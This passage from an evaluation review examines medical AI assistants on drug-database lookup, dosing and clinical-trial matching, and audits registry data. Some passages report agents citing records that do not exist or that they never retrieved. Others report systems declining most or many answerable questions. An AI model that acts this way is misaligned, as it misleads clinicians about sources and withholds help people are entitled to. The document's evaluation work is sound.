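| ToolUniverse | 0.146 | 0.796 | 0.828 | 87.9% |
| Biomni | 0.356 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 49.0% |
| DeepEvidence | 0.461 | 0.603 | 0.732 | 37.3% |
| DrugClaw, linear | 0.656 | 0.916 | 0.887 | 41.1% |
| DrugClaw, graph | 0.685 | 0.918 | 0.852 | 48.3% |

GPT-5-mini did better from memory than with the 108 ToolUniverse tools the researchers loaded, mainly because it declined to answer most questions when it had the tools.

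A lookup can go wrong even in the right database, as one test question shows. FAERS held 7,618 reports of nausea for atenolol, a blood pressure drug. DrugClaw returned 7,619, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to an update on the same day. Biomni returned 0 because its query matched nothing, and DeepEvidence returned 5,016,555, the total across all drugs. Both had sent plausible queries to openFDA but had not formatted the drug's name as the service requires. GPT-5 without tools gave the harmless answer that it did not know.

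Another question was about ChEMBL's data on the heart drug amiodarone acting on EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. ChEMBL has no such data. DrugClaw answered that it did not know. Biomni gave a plausible measurement with a cell line and a record number, but ChEMBL has no record with that number.

### What the source scores measure

The primary-source score is the average weight of an answer's citations, with original records weighted more heavily than compilations. Regulatory records and peer-reviewed sources, such as FDA labels, FAERS and PubMed, have a weight of 1.0. Curated databases such as DrugBank have a weight of 0.7, and aggregators such as SIDER have a weight of 0.5. An answer that cites the FDA label and SIDER therefore scores (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

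The same answer citing only the label would score 1.0, so a system loses points for adding a second source that agrees with the first. The average excludes citations to websites outside the scheme, so citing the label and an anonymous blog also scores 1.0. Because LiverTox counts as an aggregator, a system that correctly cites it for a question about LiverTox scores only 0.5.

A bigger problem is that the score depends on which database an answer names, whether or not the system opened it. GPT-5-mini had no tools, so it could not have consulted any record, yet it scored 0.817, higher than all three rival agents. A model evidently learns from its training text to cite the FDA label.

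DrugAudit counts a citation as faithful if it names the expected database, or if its quoted text shares two significant words with either the reference record or the reference answer. This is much weaker than checking that the cited record supports the statement, which is what citation faithfulness ought to mean. For example, DeepEvidence's figure of five million reports would pass with a citation to FAERS, because FAERS is the expected database. The score can catch a citation to an irrelevant source but not a misread record. Neither citation score checks the version of a label, and the scheme treats openFDA and DailyMed as the same source.

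Wang and colleagues also accept certain databases in place of the expected one. On questions from SIDER, for example, they accept FAERS, which DrugClaw cited 962 times. This is questionable, because SIDER takes its side effects from package inserts, whereas FAERS holds unconfirmed reports. But when the researchers disallowed all such substitutions, the lead of DrugClaw's graph mode over the best rival fell only from 11.9 to 10.8 points on the paper's composite of correctness and citation scores.

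### How far DrugClaw's lead can be trusted

The test's design favours DrugClaw. For each question, the researchers ran a query through one of DrugClaw's own connectors, kept a returned record, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a question that the record answers. DrugClaw therefore has access to the database behind each answer, while a rival may have no connection to it. If a connector returned the wrong record, DrugClaw could repeat the mistake during the test and be marked correct. A language model audited the questions and passed 95.2% of them, but the researchers chose not to have pharmacists check the whole set.

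Favouritism by the model judges is a limited concern because OpenAI makes both gpt-oss and the GPT-5 models behind all seven systems, so any bias should help DrugClaw's rivals as well. The two judges also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their grades are therefore consistent, but both models could share a misunderstanding that a pharmacist would notice.

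How unreadable grades are handled matters far more. The judges gave no machine-readable verdict for about half of the answers from DrugClaw's graph mode and about a third of those from linear mode. Wang and colleagues left these answers out of the correctness score. When they counted them as wrong instead, graph mode's composite score under the Llama judge fell from 0.632 to 0.504, just below the 0.513 for GPT-5 with no tools. Linear mode, at 0.548, stayed ahead of GPT-5.

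The composite score does not show how much of this lead comes from citations. Its formula gives correctness a weight of 0.4, so correctness can be calculated from the published figures. If unreadable verdicts are counted as wrong, linear mode's correctness is about 0.46, level with DeepEvidence, and graph mode's is about 0.37, below GPT-5. These are worst cases, since some of those answers were surely right. DrugClaw's advantage in correctness could therefore be anything from large to nil.

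The claim that DrugClaw declines questions appropriately has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report that 91% of linear mode's refusals were correct because the database had no answer, but that figure again covers only the readable verdicts. Linear mode declined about 1,550 questions, and only 917 questions in the whole test have no answer, so it must have declined at least 630 that it could have answered.

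DrugClaw also scored lower than a rival on three of the nine question types. GPT-5, answering from memory, did better at confirming a stated fact (0.505 against 0.394) and at combining a drug's approved uses from several sources (0.922 against 0.676). On questions that go from a drug to its target and then to a disease, DeepEvidence scored 0.670 and DrugClaw 0.061. DrugClaw was strongest on exact values, such as report counts, where its graph mode scored 0.666 and the best rival 0.343. This pattern makes sense because a model can memorize what a well-known drug treats but is unlikely to have memorized how many people reported nausea.

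### Why lookup matters most for warnings

Models also remember warnings badly. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) investigated why in *LABEL*. They took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases, and picked three indications (conditions the drug treats) and three contraindications (conditions that make it unsafe) for each. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin is dangerous for people with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. They then searched each drug's Wikipedia article and 40 research abstracts for the names of those diseases.

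| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio within each drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Both together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |

The odds that a fact appears are the share of facts that appear divided by the share that do not. For Wikipedia, the odds are 20.3/79.7, or about 0.25, for indications and 9.8/90.2, or about 0.11, for contraindications, so the simple odds ratio is about 2.3. The published ratio differs slightly because the researchers compared each drug's benefits with its own risks. Without this comparison, famous drugs could have distorted the result because they have longer articles. Half of the abstracts came from searches for adverse effects and contraindications, so a neglect of safety papers does not explain the gap.

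Models showed the same imbalance between indications and contraindications. In a closed-book test with five options, where guessing gives 20%, the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose the right indication 31.5% of the time and the largest 49.8%. On contraindications, all five models scored between 22% and 27%. On a harder test, in which the wrong options were closely related diseases, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers scored 56% to 59% on indications and 13% to 33% on contraindications.

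When a retrieved passage named the disease, however, these models improved by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. They can evidently use information about a drug's risks as well as information about its benefits, so their weakness is mostly a lack of knowledge. The best argument for lookup in this area is that it can supply the missing information on the questions where the models' memory is least reliable and a wrong answer can do the most harm.

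FDA labels are a better source for this purpose, since they list 23.7% of the indications and 22.9% of the contraindications. But the "Contraindications" section lists only 2.6% of the contraindications. Most of the others in the labels are in the boxed warning, the general warnings and the section on specific populations. A connector that fetched only the "Contraindications" section would miss most of the contraindications in the labels.

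That does not mean the labels are badly organised, because PrimeKG evidently uses "contraindication" more loosely than the FDA does. Most of the sentences that matched its contraindications were cautions, and only about a tenth were outright prohibitions. PrimeKG also lists narrow subtypes, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where a label names only the parent disease. This partly explains why even the whole label seems to omit three quarters of the facts.

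Rayeed and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia and PubMed passage with one from the label. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 contraindication questions where the label named the condition, but fell by 4.9 points on the other 211. Over all 346 questions, accuracy rose by about three points, from 26% to 29%. Part of the drop on the 211 questions may be harmless. When a passage from Wikipedia or PubMed did not mention the disease, the models chose "Not enough information" far more often. That answer counts as an error in the test, but a pharmacist would prefer it to a guess.

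The study tested only small open models, and a frontier model can probably list many more contraindications from memory. The link with training text is a correlation, because the developers of most models do not publish their training data. Missing information is also a problem for stronger systems. Fortune (2026) reported on NOHARM, a study in which researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network ran 1,100 real clinical cases through each of several AI systems. Omissions made up 76.6% of the harmful errors.

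### Adding drug evidence to an exam

Kazemzadeh and colleagues measured how evidence about drugs affected models' answers to 141 multiple-choice questions from a website that prepares pharmacists for the American licensing exam. Their pipeline, DrugRAG, has three steps. OpenAI's o3 reduces the question to three to six key terms. A commercial service called Medical Chat turns these into a summary of up to 200 words on the drug's uses, dose limits, contraindications and interactions. The model under test then receives the summary along with the question and answers it.

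The researchers applied this to the five weakest of their ten models. All five improved, but each also got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

| Model | Without evidence | With evidence | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 42 | 10 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 30 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 22 | 9 |
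| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 35 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 28 | 15 |

The last two columns show that, with the evidence, 35 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a net gain of ten. Kazemzadeh and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a split like this could easily arise if the evidence were equally likely to change an answer in either direction. For this model it could (p = 0.245). The gains were statistically significant only for the three open models at the top of the table.

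The experiment gives limited support to connectors. The researchers considered querying drug databases directly but found them insufficient for broad pharmacy questions. Results from openFDA needed substantial processing, DrugBank requires a licence and is designed more for research, and RxNorm gives no clinical recommendations. The evidence instead came from one AI system, using terms chosen by another, o3. Since o3 alone scored 89% on these questions, its choice of terms may explain some of the improvement. GPT-5 scored 92% without help, and the study did not test whether evidence would improve a model that good. An exam question also supplies the relevant facts about the patient, which a medication review on a real record does not.

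### Checking for dangerous combinations

In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison that included drug interactions. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, access to South Korea's official data on drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, in childhood or in combination. Software searched the data by meaning and by keyword, and the model answered from the best matches. One question was about celecoxib and ketorolac, two painkillers that can each cause severe stomach and bowel reactions. The system correctly advised against taking them together.

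Each of the three categories had 100 questions, half about contraindicated drugs and half about drugs with no such restriction.

| Category | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy with retrieval | Contraindications missed with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.52 | 0.94 | 5 of 50 |
| Children | 0.50 | 0.92 | 6 of 50 |
| Interactions | 0.51 | 0.79 | 21 of 50 |

The abstract gives 0.89 for interactions, but the paper's detailed results support 0.79.

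Retrieval raised accuracy in every category, but it made the errors on drug interactions more dangerous. A program that called all 100 drug pairs contraindicated would have an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o mini alone scored 0.51 and 0.67, so it must have called almost every pair contraindicated, which is useless as advice but misses hardly any dangerous combinations. With retrieval, the system classified 21 of the 50 contraindicated pairs as not contraindicated.

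The likely cause is that the database lists only contraindications. A safe pair has no entry, so a failed search looks the same as a search for a safe pair, and the model treated the missing record as evidence of safety. The records did exist, because Bang and colleagues had drawn the contraindicated pairs from the same database. An interaction search also has to match two drugs at once, so it can fail in more ways. A safer design would first confirm that it had identified both drugs, then look up the pair by identifier, and report "no entry found" instead of "not contraindicated". Even then, the answer would reflect only one database, and interaction databases often disagree.

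### Doses

A model could quote a drug label accurately and still get a dosing question wrong, because the answer can also depend on when the person took earlier doses. Suppose a painkiller's label allows two tablets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. Someone who took two at 8 pm, two at 2 am and two at 8 am might ask at 2 pm whether they can take more. Six hours have passed since the last dose, but they have already had six tablets in the past 24 hours and must wait until 8 pm.

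*Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) presents DoseBench, which tests models on questions of this kind about over-the-counter drugs. The model answers yes, no or ambiguous. In one condition it receives a sheet of facts about the product, and in another it receives a reminder to check the tablet strength, earlier doses, elapsed time and 24-hour total. Comparing the two conditions helps to distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that misapplies them, and a connector can help only with the first problem.

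Systems that search the literature also make dosing errors. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI search service for clinicians. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that it recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. These individual failures do not give an error rate, but they show that a system can retrieve real research and still give bad advice.

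The most recent dosing study comes from Doximity, which compared its new dose verification tool with general-purpose AI models. Hughes (2026) reported the results in October in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. Doximity found that its own tool did better and the general models made many errors, some dangerous. The company has a product to promote and competes with the developers of those models for the same doctors. Its assistant had also come first in NOHARM, but OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputes that score and objects that the study allowed retests.

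Doximity's result is plausible, because the company designed its assistant to avoid giving doses from memory. Doximity says that validated tools supply the doses and that each tool addresses a specific failure, such as an invented dose. If such a system did better than a model working from memory, that would be evidence for lookup in general. To show that Doximity's tool is better than its competitors', an independent group would have to compare it with general models that have access to the same dosing data.

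## Tests of trial search and patient matching

To answer a question about clinical trials, an assistant has to find the right records in the registry and report what they contain. If the question concerns a patient, it must also judge whether that patient meets the entry criteria. An assistant can do one of these tasks well and fail at another, for example by quoting a record accurately after missing a more suitable trial.

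Researchers usually evaluate search by precision and recall, as in the coding tests, and often calculate both over the first ten results. For reporting, they measure faithfulness, meaning how far the statements in an answer agree with the record. For matching, they measure sensitivity, the share of eligible patients the system accepts, and specificity, the share of ineligible patients it rejects.

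A missed trial is usually worse for a patient than a false match. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents a matching system, explains that staff at the trial site catch most false matches when they review the patients a system proposes. Nobody reviews the patients the system wrongly rejects, and the trial may have been their only remaining treatment option. False matches still take up staff time, and one that the review misses could expose a patient to an unsuitable treatment. The paper recommends leaving a criterion unresolved when the patient's notes do not cover it. If a trial requires a certain mutation and the notes contain no test for it, the software should flag the missing test and keep the patient on the list.

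### Finding the records

A search can fail because the query is too precise. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) describes a system in which a language model extracted each patient's main diagnosis and sent it to ClinicalTrials.gov. The diagnoses were correct, but terms such as "adenocarcinoma of the bronchus" returned few trials because sponsors describe the same disease in different ways. The registry expands some synonyms but does not search by similarity of meaning. The developers therefore merged the results of several queries for each patient. They accepted more irrelevant trials to miss fewer relevant ones, since a model would do the first round of filtering. They also restricted the search to trials marked as recruiting, which works only if that status is up to date.

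Missed trials are hard to count because nobody can read a whole registry for each test patient. The best-known public tests come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of competitions for search systems. The 2022 competition used 50 invented patients and 375,580 trials. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors judged only the trials that the competing systems had ranked highly, about 700 per patient. If every system missed a suitable trial, it was not judged and did not lower any system's measured recall.

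Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, avoided this problem by starting from the trials. Investigators at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote descriptions of 126 invented patients, each designed to fit a specific trial among 1,373 at the NIH Clinical Center. The researchers checked whether that trial appeared in a system's first ten results. Their own system, TrialGPT 2.0, found it for 70% of patients, averaged over 11 NIH institutes and centers. The original TrialGPT found it for 54%, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking for 43%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 21%.

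The comparison favours TrialGPT because the researchers supplied it with all 1,373 trials, while the two chatbots had to search the NIH website themselves. The chatbots' lower scores may reflect poor searching, poor judgement or both. The tests date from May 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models. Missing the intended trial is not always serious, since another may suit the patient. For 95% of the invented patients, TrialGPT 2.0's first ten results included at least one trial that clinicians would recommend.

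### Reporting what the records say

*Faithful by Design* (2026) compares summaries written by language models with the registry's structured data for 200 trials, of which 146 are on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. It uses only completed trials with posted results, because a claim about an outcome can't be checked without a recorded outcome. It therefore excludes trials that are still recruiting, which are the ones patients ask about.

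*ClinAgent* (Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that works much like a connected assistant. Its model has three tools. One turns a question into a ClinicalTrials.gov search and saves the records in a local table, another runs Python code on that table, and the third searches PubMed. Because the code runs only on records already fetched, a user who asks how many trials have tested a drug could get the number downloaded so far rather than the total.

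The evaluation had three phases, which measured whether the agent produced an answer, how well it used its tools, and how experts rated its answers.

| Measure | Gemini 3.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2, thinking mode | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal achievement | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Plan quality | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Tool calls that worked first time | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Expert rating, correctness | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
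| Expert rating, factuality | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Overall score | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

For goal achievement, Vaccarella and colleagues counted a query as a success if the response was relevant to it. A false answer on the right topic therefore scored 1, so Gemini's perfect score does not mean that its answers were right. Agents got credit for plan quality if they recovered from a failed call, which is why the plan quality score is so much higher than the share of calls that worked first time.

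DeepSeek's thinking mode had the best plans but by far the worst factual ratings, so skilful use of tools did not lead to accurate answers. The overall score averages the three phases, which puts the two DeepSeek versions almost level even though the experts rated the thinking mode less than half as high as the other for factuality. The paper does not give the number of queries or experts, and the published success rates are consistent with as few as 16 queries.

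### Telling memory from lookup

An assistant can also answer a question about a trial correctly from memory, without opening the registry. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) tested how well four models could recall 675 Phase 3 cancer trials with posted results. The models had no search tool. Fezzi gave them each trial's design, including the drugs, endpoints and eligibility criteria, but withheld the title, NCT number and enrolment figure. Each model was asked whether it recognised the trial and, if so, to give its name, NCT number and outcome.

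Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact NCT number for 69% of the trials, and the lowest-scoring of the four models did so for 43%. Nobody can work out an eight-digit number from a trial's design, so the models must have learned the numbers from their training data. Asking a model whether it knows a trial is much less informative, since all four claimed to recognise at least 89% of them.

The models also recalled many outcomes, but not reliably. Their definite answers matched the registry 72% to 87% of the time. Of the trials that Claude labeled from memory as stopped early, 30% had been completed, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53%.

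Fezzi was mainly interested in whether models can forecast which trials will be completed. The last two columns of the table give the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The first of these columns covers the 675 trials, and the second covers 136 others whose status became final on or after December 1, 2025.

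| Model | Exact NCT number | Remembered outcome correct | AUC, 675 trials | AUC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 79% | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 72% | 0.716 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 82% | 0.828 | 0.590 |

All four models did worse on the later trials. They may have remembered the results of some earlier trials, but the later trials may also have been harder to forecast. Memory does not seem to explain Claude's lead over GPT-5.5. Claude's training data run to June 2026 and GPT-5.5's to December 2025, yet Claude led by only 0.01 on trials that ended between those dates and by 0.24 on trials too recent to be in either model's training data. The 0.24 lead is based on only nine stopped trials. Claude helped write the analysis code and the paper, though Fezzi is releasing every model reply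 so that others can check the numbers.

The audit also found that the registry's enrolment field shows the planned number of patients at first and the actual number after the trial ends. In stopped trials, the median actual enrolment was 47% of the plan, so the field reveals the outcome. An assistant that reports this number without saying whether it is planned or actual could make a large trial that stopped early look like a small one.

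A correct NCT number, title and outcome therefore do not show that an assistant consulted the registry. Large cancer trials with published results are probably easier for a model to recall than small early ones, so the rates may be lower for other trials. But researchers are likely to test assistants on well-known trials, because the right answers are easy to confirm.

The fact in a test question must be newer than the model's training data. Choosing trials with recent results is not enough. The models still named 36% to 66% of trials whose results appeared in 2025 or later, because the records had existed for years before that. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every dated version of a record, so a tester can find a trial whose status changed last month and ask about that change.

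A tester who controls the connector's data can also alter a record to check whether the assistant uses it. If the real entry gives a planned enrolment of 300 and the test copy gives 340, an assistant that answers 340 has used the copy, while one that answers 300 has relied on memory or another source. The tester can also remove a record from the copy. The assistant should then report that the search found nothing, and if it confidently describes the trial instead, the information came from elsewhere.

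A hospital that uses another company's connector usually can't change the data, but it may be able to check the tool log, as OpenAI's customers can. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) includes this check in its scoring. Its agents search the medical literature to answer 65 questions about treatments, and their answers should agree with 50 systematic reviews published between July and October 2026 by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence. The same log check would work for NCT numbers.

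Software checks each identifier in the answer against a list of those the tools returned during the session. An answer loses six points for a citation that is not on the list, more than the five it gets for stating the correct direction and size of the effect. On a question worth 12 points, an otherwise perfect answer with one such citation scores (12 − 6) / 12 = 0.5, which counts as a fail. Gumus first tried a language model as the judge, but it penalised some legitimate citations and missed some that the agent had never retrieved.

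The agent cited something it had not retrieved in only 8 of 780 runs with four open-weight models. This is encouraging, but the check counts an identifier as retrieved if it appeared anywhere in a search result, even if the agent saw only the title. The agent could then write its claim from memory and attach the citation. The relevance of cited sources is also much harder to score. On the same 169 answers, one model judge penalised irrelevant sources in 1% and another in 43%.

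Gumus also tested agents without access to the Cochrane reviews containing the answers or to anything published after the reviews' search dates. Average scores fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57. Part of the drop came from 43 of 160 runs that ended without an answer because the agent kept searching until it ran out of messages. When the reviews were available, 2.3% of answers failed if the agent had read the relevant review, compared with 29.8% if it never retrieved it. Physicians are still reviewing the author's draft scoring criteria, but the citation check does not depend on them.

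### Matching patients to trials

Most research on matching has used simplified patients or small samples. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) found 31 relevant studies published between 2020 and 2025. Sixteen used synthetic patients, 14 used real ones and one used both. Only two drew on randomised trials that were still running. GPT-4 usually did best when researchers compared models directly, but the studies' data and measures differed too much for their scores to be ranked against each other. Morrison and colleagues also warn that models may have memorised the public test sets, and recommend testing on private data as well.

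Scores for single criteria can overstate how well a system judges whole trials. The original TrialGPT judged 87.3% of criteria correctly, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*. If a trial had ten criteria and errors were independent, all ten judgements would be right only about 26% of the time (0.873 to the tenth power). The final verdict would be right more often, because a mistake on one criterion makes no difference if the patient fails another. Still, Ghosh and colleagues describe a study of six stroke trials in which F1 was 0.91 for criteria and 0.81 for whole trials.

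Performance can also vary widely from trial to trial. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested ChatGPT-4.0, now long out of date, on 124 cases from breast cancer meetings. Across trials, specificity stayed between 83% and 96%, but sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%. A hospital that tested such a system on one trial could badly misjudge how it would do on the next.

Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted TrialGPT to run on a small open model inside UT Health San Antonio. They used it to screen 149 patients for one trial on psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. Experts judged 11 of the patients eligible. The system found nine of these, missed two and wrongly accepted three others. Its accuracy was 96.7%, but rejecting every patient would have given 92.6%, so sensitivity (9 of 11, or 81.8%) is much more informative. With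 so few eligible patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 95%.

Both missed patients scored about 1.7 on a scale where 2 counted as a match. A lower threshold would have included them, though probably with more false matches. Two of the three wrongly matched patients had Lewy body disease, which the system mistook for Alzheimer's. The third had a heart condition that had recently worsened, which the protocol excludes for safety. A person still has to review the matches because of errors like this.

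A human screener looked at 55 of the same patients and found only four of the 11 eligible ones. The system had chosen those 55 by its own scores, but they included every eligible patient in the full group. Syed and colleagues suggest that screeners short of time tend to reject borderline cases.

### TrialGPT 2.0 at five sites

Fang and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation, using 288 past cases from five American organisations. Their system, which ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, assesses eligibility and also estimates whether a trial is worth pursuing for the patient. Each site supplied its own list of candidate trials.

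| Site | Cases | Candidate trials |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Office of Patient Recruitment | 19 | 1,373 |
| Cholangiocarcinoma Foundation, a bile duct cancer charity | 10 | 649 |
| University of Illinois Cancer Center | 15 | 1,871 |
| UPMC Hillman Cancer Center, Pittsburgh | 144 | 17 |
| National Cancer Institute | 100 | 9 |

At the first four sites, the system's top ten included at least one trial that clinicians recommended in 91% of cases. However, 144 of the 188 cases came from Pittsburgh, where there were only 17 trials to choose from, which made a match in the top ten easier. Clinicians also reviewed only the trials that the system had rated "Highly Recommended", so the result doesn't show how many good trials the system missed.

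The National Cancer Institute's cases allow a count of misses, since clinicians judged all nine trials for each of 100 patients. TrialGPT 2.0's own labels matched the final labels on 89.0% of the 900 pairs. Clinicians' labels matched on 94.0% with its help and 94.2% without. The comparison favours the clinicians, because the final labels came largely from their own judgements. Excluding time spent reading the patient's case, clinicians took 58 seconds per patient to decide on the nine trials with the system's help, compared with 130 without it.

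The most serious errors were rating a poor fit as highly recommended and rating a highly recommended trial as a poor fit. Fang and colleagues report the total number of these errors and the number of poor fits rated too highly. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of good trials rejected.

| Who judged | Poor fit rated "Highly Recommended" | Good trial rated a poor fit |
|---|---|---|
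| Clinicians alone | 14 | 2 |
| Clinicians with TrialGPT 2.0 | 1 | 4 |
| TrialGPT 2.0 alone | 8 | 3 |

The system helped clinicians avoid false matches but did not reduce missed trials, which are worse for patients. Missed trials rose from two to four, though this could easily be chance. Still, the paper's suggestion that assistance may reduce serious reversals holds only for false matches.

The researchers also used TrialGPT 2.0 in live meetings at the Illinois center from February to July 2026. The system and the staff searched separately for trials for each of 27 cancer patients, and doctors then chose from both lists. Of the 54 trials the doctors selected, TrialGPT 2.0 alone had found 37, the staff alone had found nine, and both had found eight. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

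TrialGPT 2.0 proposed 339 trials, about 13 per patient. Doctors found patients ineligible for only 12 of them, but used their clinical judgement to reject another 282 for which patients were eligible, for example because the patient was too frail or a standard treatment was better.

The system missed trials because it applied the eligibility rules too literally. In three cases, staff found all the chosen trials. One patient had a lung tumour that doctors had first mistaken for the spread of another cancer. The system ruled out a trial for untreated patients because the record showed earlier chemotherapy, but the doctors recognised that the lung cancer had effectively gone untreated. Another patient had received a drug between two treatments that the protocol required back to back. In the third case, the system ranked relevant trials too low because of the patient's frailty and dementia. It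 also suggested trials for the wrong disease, mutation or treatment sequence.

The organisations now use the system through a website whose trial lists update every week. Fang and colleagues developed the system they evaluated. They did not measure how many patients joined a trial, and a recommendation helps a patient only if the trial site accepts them and they decide to take part.

### Randomised evidence on prescreening

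One of the studies that Fang and colleagues cite did count enrolment. Ozan Unlu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening for a heart failure trial. Their tool, RECTIFIER, uses RAG to find relevant passages in a patient's notes, and GPT-4 answers a question about each criterion. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in an earlier test on past records, RECTIFIER judged 13 criteria with 97.9% to 100% accuracy, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff.

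Staff briefly reviewed the patients that RECTIFIER accepted. Callers then invited eligible patients from both groups without knowing how each had been screened. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* and HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* report the following results:

| Result | AI-assisted | Manual |
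|---|---|---|
| Patients found eligible | 458 | 284 |
| Share of the group found eligible | 20.4% | 12.7% |
| Patients enrolled | 35 | 19 |

The trial's main measure was the time to an eligibility decision. Patients in the AI group reached a decision at roughly 1.78 times the rate of patients in the manual group (hazard ratio 1.78). About 7% to 8% of eligible patients enrolled in each group, so the extra enrolment came from finding more candidates in the same period.

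This study is the best evidence that AI screening can get more patients into a trial, but it covers one trial in one hospital system. Staff reviewed only the charts that the tool had accepted, so nobody knows how many eligible patients it rejected. The tool checked patient records against fixed criteria and did not search a registry, so the result can't be extended to an assistant that looks for trials itself. Unlu and two senior colleagues hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

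A second randomised evaluation compared staff alone, AI alone and the two together on hundreds of real cancer records. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff and AI together were the most accurate. The evaluation used past records, so it measured how well each approach identified eligible patients, not how many later enrolled.

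## Audits of the databases themselves

A test whose answer key comes from a database cannot detect errors in that database. Audits can detect them by comparing the records with another source, such as the original documents or a second database. They show how often an assistant could report a record faithfully and still mislead the user.

### Recruitment status in trial registries

ClinicalTrials.gov depends on sponsors to keep their entries up to date, although a sponsor may delegate this to the lead investigator, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. If the sponsor does not report that enrolment has stopped, the registry still lists the trial as open.

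Data Lookout's *The One-Word Test for Abandoned Clinical Trials* (2026) compared the recruitment status in each trial's record with the primary completion date, by which the sponsor expected to finish collecting data on the trial's main question. On August 16, 2026, 13,517 of the 47,419 trials listed as recruiting (28.5%) had passed that date. One of them, NCT01185132, had an estimated completion date of July 2018, and nobody had edited its record since June 2014.

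Some of these trials were surely still open, because trials often recruit more slowly than planned. The 28.5% is therefore the share of internally inconsistent records, and the share of closed trials could be much lower. The count also excludes trials that stopped recruiting early.

According to the registry's glossary, quoted in *Repurposing of NKA inhibitors (‘cardiac glycosides’)*, a trial's status becomes "unknown" once its completion date has passed and nobody has verified the status for two years. A closed trial can thus be listed as recruiting for a long time before its status changes. NCT01185132 seems to meet both conditions but still had the status "Recruiting", so the rule evidently misses some records.

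Outdated trial records are an old problem, and how common they are varies by field. In 2014, *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source for Semi-Automated Point-Of-Care Trial Eligibility Screening* found that 46% of the cataract trials listed as open had a completion date in the past, compared with 15% of those on neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* followed 490 COVID-19 trials for two years and concluded that 66.7% had outdated records. That figure is probably too high, because it includes every trial labelled "not recruiting" after its planned start date, and some of those may have finished enrolling. The firmer finding is that about a third of the trials were still labelled "recruiting" after their completion date.

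Two registries can also disagree about the same trial. Fleminger and Goldacre (2018), in *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies*, compared 10,492 trials registered in both the United States and the European Union. The registries disagreed on whether the trial was complete in 16.2% of cases, and in nine out of ten of these, only ClinicalTrials.gov listed it as completed. An assistant that searched only the European register would have described many finished trials as ongoing.

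Even when a trial is open, the nearest hospital may have stopped enrolling. *Conceptual Framework to Support Clinical Trial Optimization and End-to-End Enrollment Workflow* reported in 2019 that a change at one site could take about five months to reach the public registries. DIA Global Forum's *Documenting the “Last Mile” Leak in the Patient Recruitment Pipeline* reported that, in a pilot study of people trying to join cancer trials, nine patients contacted a trial and learned that it was no longer recruiting.

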